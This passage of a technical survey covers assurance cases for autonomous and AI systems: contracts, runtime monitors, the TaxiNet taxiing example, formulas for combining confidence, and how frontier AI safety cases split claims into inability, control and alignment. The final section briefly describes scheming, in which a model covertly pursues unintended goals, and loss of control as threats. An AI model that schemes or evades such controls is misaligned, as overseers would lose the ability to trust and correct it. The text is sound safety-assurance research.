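When true subclaims fail to prove the parent claim, the author can write better subclaims, ask engineers to change the system, or weaken the parent claim. Each repair adds new statements that need their own evidence.

### Contracts

A brake that slows the robot at 2 m/s² on one floor may not do so on another. A contract makes such conditions explicit. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, define it as a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings and a guarantee that the component provides when they hold. The robot's parts might have these contracts:

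| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The hall is lit; the robot's speed is at most 2 m/s | It reports a standing person at a distance of 4 m |
| Planner | Each report arrives within 0.1 s; the battery is at least 20% charged | Speed never exceeds 2 m/s; braking starts within 0.5 s of the detector sending a report and lasts until the person has left |
| Brake | The floor is dry; the battery is at least 20% charged | It slows the robot at 2 m/s² or more |

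The assume-guarantee rule joins contracts together. Write ⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩ for "any system that contains component *M* and satisfies *A* also satisfies *P*". The rule is

if ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩ and ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩, then ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩

where "true" means that there is no assumption and ∥ means that the two components run together. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the reason it works. *M*₂ ensures *A* in any system, including one that contains *M*₁, and *M*₁ ensures *P* in any system where *A* holds.

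The planner limits the robot's speed to 2 m/s, and the detector relies on that limit to report the person at 4 m. The robot then stops 2 m short, as before, and waits. The stopping claim follows if the hall is lit, the floor is dry, the battery is charged and reports arrive promptly. The table shows that no part guarantees prompt arrival, so the wireless link needs a contract too. It also shows that two parts rely on the battery, so a battery fault could cause both to fail.

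On a wet floor, the brake's assumption fails. The robot slows at only 0.8 m/s², but the brake has not broken its contract, which covers only dry floors. At 2 m/s the robot still stops in 3.5 m, although the contracts no longer prove it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) note in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts in general don't show how safe a system is when they are broken.

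McGeorge and Glomsrud, who work at the classification society DNV, build modular assurance cases from contracts. One module argues that each component meets its contract, and a separate module for each link argues that one component's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. If engineers replace the brake in a system with a detector and a brake, they redo the brake's module and its links but can keep the detector's module. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) also counts the interfaces between modules as part of the case.

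*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that contracts are not enough if information changes meaning between components, so those interfaces need care. Suppose the detector measures an object as 4 m from a camera mounted 0.8 m behind the front bumper, and the planner treats this as the distance from the bumper. Both programs work as designed, but the robot has 0.8 m less room than the planner calculates.

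Contracts for learned parts usually hold only with some probability, and that probability is easy to misread. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. Suppose a braking contract assumes a dry floor, but 90 of 100 trials take place on a wet one, and the brake is too weak in five of the ten dry trials. The contract holds in 95% of trials, even though the brake fails in half of the trials the contract was meant to cover. *CUBICS* (2026) avoids pooling different conditions by giving a learned component a separate contract for each situation, but leaves testing contracts joined across several components to future work.

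### Circular assumptions

Suppose engineers change the planner so that it keeps to 2 m/s only if the detector's reports are on time. The detector's reports are on time only if the robot keeps to 2 m/s, because images blur at higher speeds. Each contract now assumes what the other guarantees. If the robot travels at 4 m/s and the reports are late, both assumptions are false, so neither part has broken its contract, but the robot may still hit someone.

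*Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) resolves a similar loop by induction over time. The robot must start at a safe speed with a working detector. Each part must then guarantee its property for the next moment, assuming only that the other part has behaved correctly up to now. It follows that both parts behave correctly at every moment. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) cites 1981 work of this kind by Misra and Chandy. It also explains that the loop can't always be avoided by putting the components in a fixed order so that each relies only on earlier ones.

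Even without loops, a good assumption takes work to find, because it has to be strong enough to prove the claim but weak enough for the other component to satisfy. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* calls finding one by hand "highly non-trivial".

### Working back from the accident

One way to find assumptions is to start from the parent claim and ask what it requires of each part. The robot stops in time if

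speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration) < detection distance

At a speed of 2 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and a detection distance of 4 m, the deceleration only has to exceed 2²/(2 × 3) ≈ 0.67 m/s², well below the 2 m/s² in the original subclaim. If the author changes the brake's guarantee to "0.8 m/s² on any floor in the hall", the contracts prove the stopping claim on wet floors as well. The engineers can also use the formula to trade one value against another. On a wet floor, for example, they could allow a reaction time of almost 0.75 s.

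Czarnecki and Kuwajima do this for errors that unfold over time. Their method, MoSAFE, works back from a collision. STPA also works back from accidents to their causes, but MoSAFE adds the number of errors, or the length of interruption, needed to cause harm.

In their worked example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s and plans to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 m short. If something interrupts the braking, the car can make up for it by braking later at up to 8 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima calculate that interruptions totalling less than 1.97 s can't cause a collision, while 2.76 s could cause one at 7.8 m/s. They then work back through the modules:

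1. The planner fails to brake only at moments when the tracker shows no vehicle ahead.
2. The tracker can make up for some of the detector's misses, but it never adds any.
3. At ten frames a second, the approach lasts at most 150 frames. Fewer than 19 misses in those frames therefore can't cause a collision.

The requirement is only as good as the models of the car and its software, and this simple version ignores reaction delays. A version fitted to a real car's software predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses were safe, but collisions in the simulator began at 24. The prediction was too low mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever the detector missed the vehicle. An underestimate like this keeps the argument sound, but it may lead to a requirement for a better detector than the car needs.

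Czarnecki and Kuwajima also propose a safety-case template that sets aside part of the permitted risk for situations missing from the list. If the robot's limit is ten strikes per million approaches, the author might allow six in dim aisles, three in bright aisles and one in all unlisted conditions. The last figure is the hardest to support. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest estimating it from established catalogues of driving scenarios, but a catalogue can't show the frequency of situations that its compilers also missed.

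MoSAFE needs modules to exchange signals that people can interpret, such as "vehicle ahead at 30 m". It doesn't work for systems made mainly of neural networks, whose modules exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning.

### The taxiing aircraft

A computer can also generate the assumption about a network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

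They first checked a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft, assuming perfect vision, and found no way to break either limit. They then removed the network and let its estimates take any value. An algorithm traced back from every unsafe state to find the sequences of estimates that lead there. The other sequences form the weakest assumption, the loosest condition on the network that still keeps the aircraft safe.

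Many wrong estimates still satisfy this condition. If the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right, it needs to turn left. The network can wrongly estimate that the aircraft is on the line, or that it is pointing straight ahead, as long as the combined estimate still makes the controller turn left. A test that counted every wrong estimate as a failure would be stricter than safety requires.

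The assumption is also much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With three possible positions across the taxiway, the assumption has seven states and the model has 99. With 101 positions, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the calculation took about 82 s on a laptop.

Proving that the camera and network always satisfy the assumption is infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues use the assumption as a monitor that aborts the manoeuvre when the estimates violate it. Since the monitor can't know the aircraft's true position, it checks a stricter version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. A model checker confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either limit in the model. However, the probability that the network violates the assumption approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network, so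 the aircraft will almost certainly abort on a long enough journey. The safety case therefore needs evidence that aborting is safe, a claim that is more plausible on an empty taxiway than on one that crosses a runway.

A second study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), replaced the camera and network with error rates measured on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network recognised this 67.5% of the time. The study also added a guard that checks the network's internal activity for patterns associated with mistakes. The guard passed 82.1% of the images, and on these the network's accuracy for heading rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated risk of breaking the limits also fell.

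If an image fails the guard's check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. With a limit of ten, the probability under the model that a series of images causes an abort is about 0.179¹⁰, or one in 30 million. This assumes the failures are independent, but successive images look alike, as the robot's camera frames do, so aborts could be much more common.

The calculation also assumes that the images are representative and that conditions don't change. Watson and colleagues showed how much this matters by separating bright images from dark ones. The network judged the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far during two stretches of 20 time steps each, if it is at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight:

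| Light in the first stretch | Light in the second stretch | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Error rates from all images pooled | Same | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times too high for a bright taxiway and far too low for a dark one.

Watson and colleagues prove a contract-like rule for journeys where the order of light and dark is not known in advance. Suppose that an aircraft that starts a stretch in an acceptable condition also ends it in one unless it strays, and that the probability of straying on each stretch is at most ε. Then the probability of straying at least once over *k* stretches, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*. If ε is 1%, this bound reaches 63% for 100 stretches, so a guarantee that seems strong for one stretch may be of little use for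 a whole day.

### Keeping the parts apart

Engineers can prevent some interactions instead of listing them. The robot's map program delayed braking because it could occupy the processor for long periods. With partitioning, the computer could divide every 0.1 s into two fixed slots, 0.06 s for the braking program and 0.04 s for everything else. The braking program would then never wait more than 0.04 s for its next turn, even if someone later installed a program the engineers had never seen. A restricted interface also prevents interactions, for example by letting the map program send maps to the planner but not speed or braking commands.

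In *Assurance Cases for Block-configurable Software*, Hawkins, Miyazawa and colleagues use such limits to simplify the argument. Their software consists of reusable blocks, which a data file connects in different ways to perform different functions. They assume that only one function runs at a time, so they can argue about each separately. Ten functions then need ten arguments, but if any of them could run together, there would be 1,013 more combinations to cover. They also derive constraints on the data file, which serve as a contract between the people who write the blocks and those who connect them. To add a function that uses existing blocks, engineers need only show that its data meet the constraints.

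The case then needs a subclaim that the limits hold. For the robot, engineers could install a program designed to take over the processor and measure whether the braking program still gets its slot. They should also check what happens when a program crashes. Partitioning wastes some processor time, because the time reserved for braking goes unused when the robot has nothing to stop for. It also doesn't prevent the map program or the brake from draining the battery they share.

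### Testing the whole system

A claim about the complete robot can cover interactions that nobody has listed or prevented. The author adds a subclaim such as "the complete robot stopped as predicted in trials under working conditions" and uses it to support the side-claim that the stopping formula omits nothing important.

Measuring stopping distances provides much more information than counting strikes. Twenty trials without a strike show only, with 95% confidence, that the robot strikes people in fewer than 14% of approaches. But if the formula predicts 2 m and the robot sometimes needs 2.6 m to stop, something is missing. At 2 m/s, the extra 0.6 m could be a delay of 0.3 s, perhaps because the planner checks for new reports only every 0.3 s. Engineers can find this fault while the robot still has 1.4 m to spare.

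Field data can support the parent claim directly, but a limit of one strike per million approaches requires about three million approaches without a strike, as in the test for joint misses. One robot making 100 approaches a day would need 82 years, and a hundred robots would need 300 days.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend combining whole-system tests with models. Tests run the real software and need no model but can miss rare failures, while models cover every case they describe but may describe the system wrongly. They therefore used their model to choose the most dangerous moment for missed detections and tested only that moment. The 500 simulations took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer, and they estimate random testing would have needed orders of magnitude more. In the layered approach they follow, simulation checks the model, trials on a closed course check the simulation, and driving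 on real roads mainly reveals situations nobody had considered.

### Claiming less

If the evidence still doesn't support the parent claim, the author can narrow it. "The robot does not strike a standing person in the hall" might become "The robot does not strike a standing person in the bright aisles of the hall". This is an honest repair if the new claim is still useful and people keep the robot in the bright aisles.

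Watson and colleagues give the example of a simulated racing car. Starting in good conditions, the car has a worst-case error probability of 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. They suggest that the car may be acceptable for use on a clockwise track but would need more work before use on a counterclockwise one. AI developers do something similar when they set conditions of use for a model.

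In the earlier example, dim aisles accounted for only 5% of approaches but most of the risk. Keeping the robot out of them would reduce the overall rate of strikes from about one in 17,000 approaches to one in 100,000. This requires some means of keeping it out, such as a light sensor. If the sensor misses 2% of dim approaches, the rate is about one in 91,000. The case also has to cover a lamp that fails while the robot is already in the aisle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's template does not cover such situations, but they say that a complete safety case would have to analyse them.

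Narrowing the claim also moves risk to places the case no longer covers. If staff respond by pushing heavy trolleys through the dim aisles themselves, the claim about the robot may be true while the warehouse becomes more dangerous. A buyer may also remember "does not strike a person" and forget the conditions, so the author should state them in the top claim.

The table matches each kind of gap to the repairs most likely to help.

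| Gap | Repairs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | Derive subclaims from the parent claim; reserve some risk for unlisted items; test the whole system; narrow the claim to exclude untested conditions | The model and the tests may omit the same item as the list |
| Property that does not carry over | Write contracts; work back from the accident; replace a network with an assumption and monitor it | An assumption may fail, or a signal may change its meaning between parts |
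| Shared cause | Compare the assumptions in different contracts; separate the parts physically; count joint failures in whole-system tests; exclude conditions in which parts fail together | Parts may share a weakness that no contract mentions, and joint failures may be too rare to appear in tests |
| Unmodelled interaction | Partition the system and restrict its interfaces; test the whole system under working conditions | Parts may still affect each other through heat, power or the physical world, or only in situations that the tests did not include |

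## Calculating confidence across a decomposition

An assessor who accepts every step of the robot's safety case may still be only 90% sure of one subclaim and 80% sure of another. These percentages are the assessor's confidence, meaning the probability they assign to each claim being true. To calculate confidence in the top claim, the assessor has to combine the percentages at each decomposition step, and how to combine them correctly depends on how the subclaims are related.

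Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a choice of formulas for different kinds of step. They allow calculation only after reviewers have found the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters. The results can help people compare two arguments, find a weak branch, or decide how much evidence a less dangerous system needs.

### Three subclaims, seven results

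Bloomfield and Rushby apply their formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Doubt is 1 minus confidence, so the doubts are 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2.

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true; dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All must be true; independent (product) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
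| Each builds on the ones before it (chain) | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal part of the problem (average) | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| The parts have different weights (weighted average) | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| One line of evidence covers everything the others do | The largest figure | 0.9 |
| Independent lines of evidence for one claim (product of doubts) | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

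(The weighted formula that Bloomfield and Rushby print swaps 0.85 and 0.8, which would give 0.86. Their result of 0.865 needs the order shown here.)

The sum of doubts is the most cautious formula. The chance that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so 0.55 is a safe lower bound however the subclaims are related. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the formula gives zero. The product assumes independence, so it is probably too low if the subclaims share a cause of failure, such as the robot's low battery.

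The chain suits a split by development phase. Here 0.89 is the assessor's confidence in the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the confidence in the third if the first two are true. For example, an assessor might judge the robot's design while assuming that the requirements are right.

The probability that all three subclaims are true can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one, which is 0.8. The last four results are above this limit, so they must measure something else.

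For the product of doubts, suppose the three figures come from braking trials, a calculation from the brake's design, and records from other warehouses, all used as evidence that the brake slows the robot at 2 m/s² or more. If they are independent, the chance that all three mislead the assessor is 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003. If all three rely on the same wrong figure for the robot's weight, confidence may be no higher than 0.9, the figure for the best evidence alone. The assumption of independence matters even more when the evidence is weak. Two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence together give 74% if they are independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

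### The cap set by the side-claim

After combining the subclaims, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side-claim:

confidence in parent = combined confidence in subclaims × confidence in side-claim

The argument needs both the side-claim and the subclaims to be true. The probability that they all are is the probability that the side-claim is true, multiplied by the probability that the subclaims are true if the side-claim is. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that the truth of the side-claim usually doesn't affect the probability that the subclaims are true. For instance, whether the list of floor surfaces omits a steel ramp doesn't affect how the brake performs on dry concrete.

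The result can't exceed confidence in the side-claim, because the combined figure for the subclaims is at most 1. If a team is 70% sure that its hazard list is complete, perfect evidence about every listed hazard still leaves the result at 70%. With three independent subclaims at 95% each, the result is 0.95³ × 0.7, or about 60%. Running more trials to raise every subclaim to 99% would bring the result to 68%. Raising confidence in the list's completeness to 90% would bring it to 77% with no more trials.

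The cap applies to what the argument can show. A robot with an incomplete hazard list may still never strike anyone, because the missing hazard may never occur. A low result therefore means that the argument gives little reason for trust, which is different from evidence of danger. To estimate the danger, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking what the risk would be if the argument were wrong:

risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + doubt × risk if it is wrong

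Suppose an assessor has 90% confidence in the robot's case and expects one strike in 100,000 approaches if the case is right, but one in 1,000 if it is wrong. The overall risk per approach is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109, or about one in 9,200. More than 90% of that risk comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

### When an average is the right answer

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the weighted average with a split over two hazards. They add a third part for everything else, including cases where both hazards occur at once.

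| Part | Share of the risk | Confidence in the subclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% |
| Everything else | 10% | 80% |

The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 90.5%. Multiplying this by the 99% confidence in the side-claim reduces it to 89.6%.

A weighted average would be the right answer if exactly one part applied. Suppose a supplier fits the robot with one of three brake models, and the assessor puts the chances of each at 60%, 30% and 10%. The assessor is 90% sure that the first model is strong enough, 95% sure of the second and 80% sure of the third. The confidence that the robot's brake is strong enough is then the weighted average, 90.5%. An average is also right for a claim about a single trip that will meet only one of three sets of conditions.

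But a robot that works in the hall for years will meet both hazards, sometimes together. The claim that none of these situations leads to a strike is false if any subclaim is false. The probability that all three subclaims are true is at least 1 − (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.2) = 65% and at most 80%, the probability of the weakest subclaim. If the subclaims are independent, it is 68%. The average of 90.5% is well above this range.

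The 90.5% figure would make sense if it meant the share of the original concerns about the parent claim that the evidence has eliminated, since Bloomfield and Rushby describe evidence as eliminating such concerns. That share would be a useful measure of progress, but they present the figure as confidence that the claim is true.

They also suggest this formula for splits over the components of a system, where it is even less suitable. If an assessor is 99% sure of the detector, 99% sure of the planner and 60% sure of the brake, the average is 86%. All three parts are on the robot at once, and confidence that they all work can't exceed 60%.

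### More evidence, less confidence

In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning instructions that never run in normal use but might run after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. They then suppose that the assessor is only 90% sure of the side-claim that the methods are diverse and independent. Multiplying 99.5% by 90% gives about 89.5%.

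They conclude that diversity adds little when confidence in the side-claim is low, but here it actually lowers confidence. Testing alone gave 95%, and adding a second favourable result cut that by more than five points. With these numbers, adding static analysis reduces confidence unless the assessor is at least 95.5% sure of independence.

This doesn't make sense, because the test results are just as good if the two methods turn out to overlap. Even if static analysis adds nothing at all, Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula for complete overlap gives 95%. A better calculation allows for both possibilities:

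0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%

Multiplication is right for a hazard list because the subclaims don't support the parent claim unless the list is complete. Here the side-claim is only a reason to count the second line of evidence in full. A lower result would be reasonable if the doubt also applied to testing, such as doubt about whether the engineers examined the right version of the program. But then the 95% for testing alone should have been lower too.

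### Shutting down an AI system within a week

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method, which offered only the product and the sum of doubts. Their example is a claim that a developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims, with confidence figures invented for illustration:

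- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (48%).
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection (81%).
- Staff take the system offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false (56%).

Multiplying the three confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 22%. The doubts add up to 115%, so the sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence. Adding a side-claim that each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, with 80% confidence, lowers the product from 22% to 17%.

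The calculation has seven inputs, because each subclaim's figure combines confidence in its evidence with confidence in a side-claim. Barrett and colleagues calculate that each input would have to be about 99.3% for overall confidence to reach 95%, and the argument in this calculation is only a fragment of a larger case. They point out that any additional claim lowers the result unless it is certain, so a more thorough argument can look worse than a careless one. The earlier method lets an assessor adjust for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments subjective.

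Bloomfield and Rushby have since reworked the example as a chain. They argue that the later subclaims already assume that the earlier ones hold, as in "within five days of detection". On this view, 22% is exact and doesn't require the subclaims to be independent.

The wording alone doesn't establish this. "Within five days of detection" specifies when the five days begin, but not how confident the assessor would be in the update after learning that detection works. Barrett and colleagues note that the three activities may share a budget, a team and research findings, in which case evidence that one works well should raise confidence in the others. If it raised the second figure to 90% and the third to 80%, the product would be 0.48 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 35%. The 22% is exact only if the assessor assumed that the earlier subclaims were true when choosing 81% and 56%.

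Even an exact probability that all three subclaims are true could understate confidence in the parent claim. If detection takes two days, the update three and the shutdown one, the first subclaim is false but the developer still finishes in six days. An assessor checking the seven-day limit would do better to estimate the total time.

### Dependent subclaims

When subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which facts affect which others and each fact has a table of probabilities.

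Suppose that the engineers responsible for the robot's detector and brake both rely on a description of the hall. The assessor is 90% sure that the description is correct. If it is, each of the two subclaims has a 95% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 40% chance. Each subclaim by itself has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 89.5%. The probability that both are true is

0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.4² ≈ 83%

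compared with 80% from multiplying 89.5% by itself. The network also shows how news about one subclaim affects the other. If trials prove the brake's subclaim false, confidence in the detector's subclaim falls from 89.5% to 64%, because the description of the hall is now suspect.

A computer can do these sums but can't derive the network from the assurance case. Someone has to work out the dependencies, because the diagram of an argument doesn't show them. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example, the network showed that part of the doubt came from the oracle, the means of deciding whether a test result is correct. They made up the probabilities and think the relationships matter more than the values.

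*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which replaces a single probability with separate amounts of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so a reader can tell too little evidence from evidence against the claim. With the paper's usual setting, 18 successful trials and no failures give 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty, while 16 successes and two failures give 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty.

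Herd and colleagues also give every link in their argument its own figures. In their worked example, complete belief in all the evidence produced a belief of only 0.86 in the top claim, because they had set belief in each link at 0.95. They acknowledge that their formulas for combining claims assume independent evidence, and that this assumption often fails, for example when several measurements use the same data set.

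### Graydon and Holloway's objections

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 earlier methods. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment or a study of past cases. Graydon and Holloway changed the details of such examples and got implausible answers.

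One problem with averaging confidence is that many strong subclaims can hide a weak one. If 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the average is 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would never accept a subclaim at 5% as true, so the case would fail before anyone calculated an average. This deals with the extreme example but not milder ones. Nineteen subclaims at 99% and one at 80% might well pass review. Their average is 98%, although the probability that all 20 are true is at most 80%.

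Another problem was that the answer could depend on how the author divided the claim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If the author replaces the first with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because a real problem usually has natural divisions and less evidence for each smaller part would mean less confidence in it. Their weighted formula provides a stronger reply, since the average stays at 72.5% if the ten new parts share the weight of the part they replaced.

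Bloomfield and Rushby have a good answer to the third problem, the hazard list. In one earlier method, when confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so the same change would lower confidence in safety from 89.9% to 0.009%.

These replies defend the formulas against particular examples, but Graydon and Holloway's main objection was the lack of tests. Bloomfield and Rushby again rely on worked examples. Practitioners are also skeptical in a study described by Barrett and colleagues, where 13 of the 19 interviewed had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

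Avoiding numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a serious strategic mistake. But they also describe how managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the space shuttle Challenger was lost, although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their own calculations only as a supplement to reviewing the argument.

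### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

Work by AI agents offers a chance to run the kind of test that Graydon and Holloway found missing, because a benchmark can check whether each task succeeded. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, developed a method for estimating the probability of success from the record of a single run:

1. A language model starts with the claim that the agent completed its task, and splits it into smaller claims.
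2. It links each of the smallest claims to evidence in the record.
3. A model estimates the probability that each of these claims is true.
4. The estimates are multiplied to give confidence in the original claim.

For a repaired program, the first split might be into "the reported bug is gone" and "the repair caused no new faults".

The main baseline was asking the same model, Qwen-3.8 27B, directly for its confidence. King and colleagues sorted the runs by confidence, divided them into ten groups, and measured the average gap between confidence and success rate.

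| Tasks | Runs | Success rate | Gap when asked directly | Gap with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 900 | 73% | 18 points | 9 points |
| Using business software | 975 | 39% | 49 points | 13 points |
| Long tasks with supplied instructions | 219 | 49% | 41 points | 11 points |

The graphs were less good at telling successes from failures. On the software repairs, a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 57% of the time, compared with 66% for direct questions and 50% for guessing. The methods did about equally well on the other two sets.

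King and colleagues also tried different formulas on the same graphs, using a separate set of business tasks. The gap was 13 points for the product, 22 for the sum of doubts and 51 for the simple average. These results support the case against averaging when every subclaim has to be true. They provide little evidence of how well the product would work for a safety case, where failures should be far rarer than in these tasks.

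The method assumes that each split is exact, meaning that the subclaims are each necessary and together sufficient. The model is instructed to choose such subclaims, but nothing checks them before the multiplication. King and colleagues checked 300 graphs afterwards, using three language models as judges. For the software repairs, the judges found the subclaims sufficient in 67% to 82% of checks on Qwen's graphs, and in 92% to 99% of checks on graphs by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence figures were less accurate than Qwen's on all three sets of tasks.

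Part of the improvement may come from multiplication itself. Models that judge a whole task tend to be overconfident, and multiplying several figures below 1 lowers the result. A missing subclaim makes the product too high and a redundant one makes it too low, so the errors may partly cancel. King and colleagues tested a simpler correction that rescaled the confidence figures using runs with known outcomes. On the business tasks, it reduced the gap from 49 points to 16 for direct questions and from 13 to 7 for the graphs. Correcting overconfidence therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the graphs' advantage on those tasks.

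An omission in a graph can distort the result. In one instance, an agent tried to give a support case an invalid status. The system rejected it, and the agent corrected the mistake and completed the task. The graph included the rejection but not the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed the rules received 10% confidence, and overall confidence fell to 8%. Someone who opened the graph could trace the low figure to that claim, find the correction in the record and overrule the estimate.

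## How safety cases for frontier AI divide their claims

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini, and the systems built on them. Developers of these models already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding safety cases, each covering a single system.

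The top claim is usually that the system will not cause severe or catastrophic harm. Authors mainly use four methods to split this claim, and they often nest one split inside another.

| Split by | Typical list | Side-claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Nothing else could cause the harm, and neither could a combination of these |
| Type of argument | The model cannot do it; safeguards prevent it; it would not do it | One argument rules out the harm completely, or several incomplete ones are unlikely to fail together |
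| Stage | Research, use by staff, release | The model is always in a listed stage, with that stage's safeguards working |
| Model and surroundings | The model; the tools, people and safeguards around it | Claims about the model still hold in those surroundings |

### Lists of threats

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers areas "including" cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It is meant to explain how OpenAI's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. If the parent claim is only that OpenAI deals with the risks those laws cover, the laws supply the list of risks to address. A claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe also needs evidence that the laws omit no catastrophic risk.

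Google DeepMind's framework sets thresholds for three categories of risk: misuse by people, AI that speeds up AI research, and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that these categories do not cover a person misusing a misaligned model, harm from mistakes, or harm from many agents interacting. DeepMind researchers had already discussed the last two in another paper.

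A developer could support the side-claim by asking outsiders to look for missing threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework at 0% on this point because the framework mentioned no outside procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release. The paper recommended that the developer commit to one. A systematic method such as STPA can also help find missing threats.

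### Cannot, is prevented, or would not

The split by type of argument comes from *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues. They proposed four arguments: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would prevent one, the system is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Later authors mostly use the first three and call them inability, control and alignment.

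Other researchers have kept these types and refined them. In 2024 Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues applied them to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They separated the claim that a model cannot scheme from the claim that it could not do harm by scheming. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since written templates and sketches for individual types, including an argument that a model lacks dangerous cyberattack abilities.

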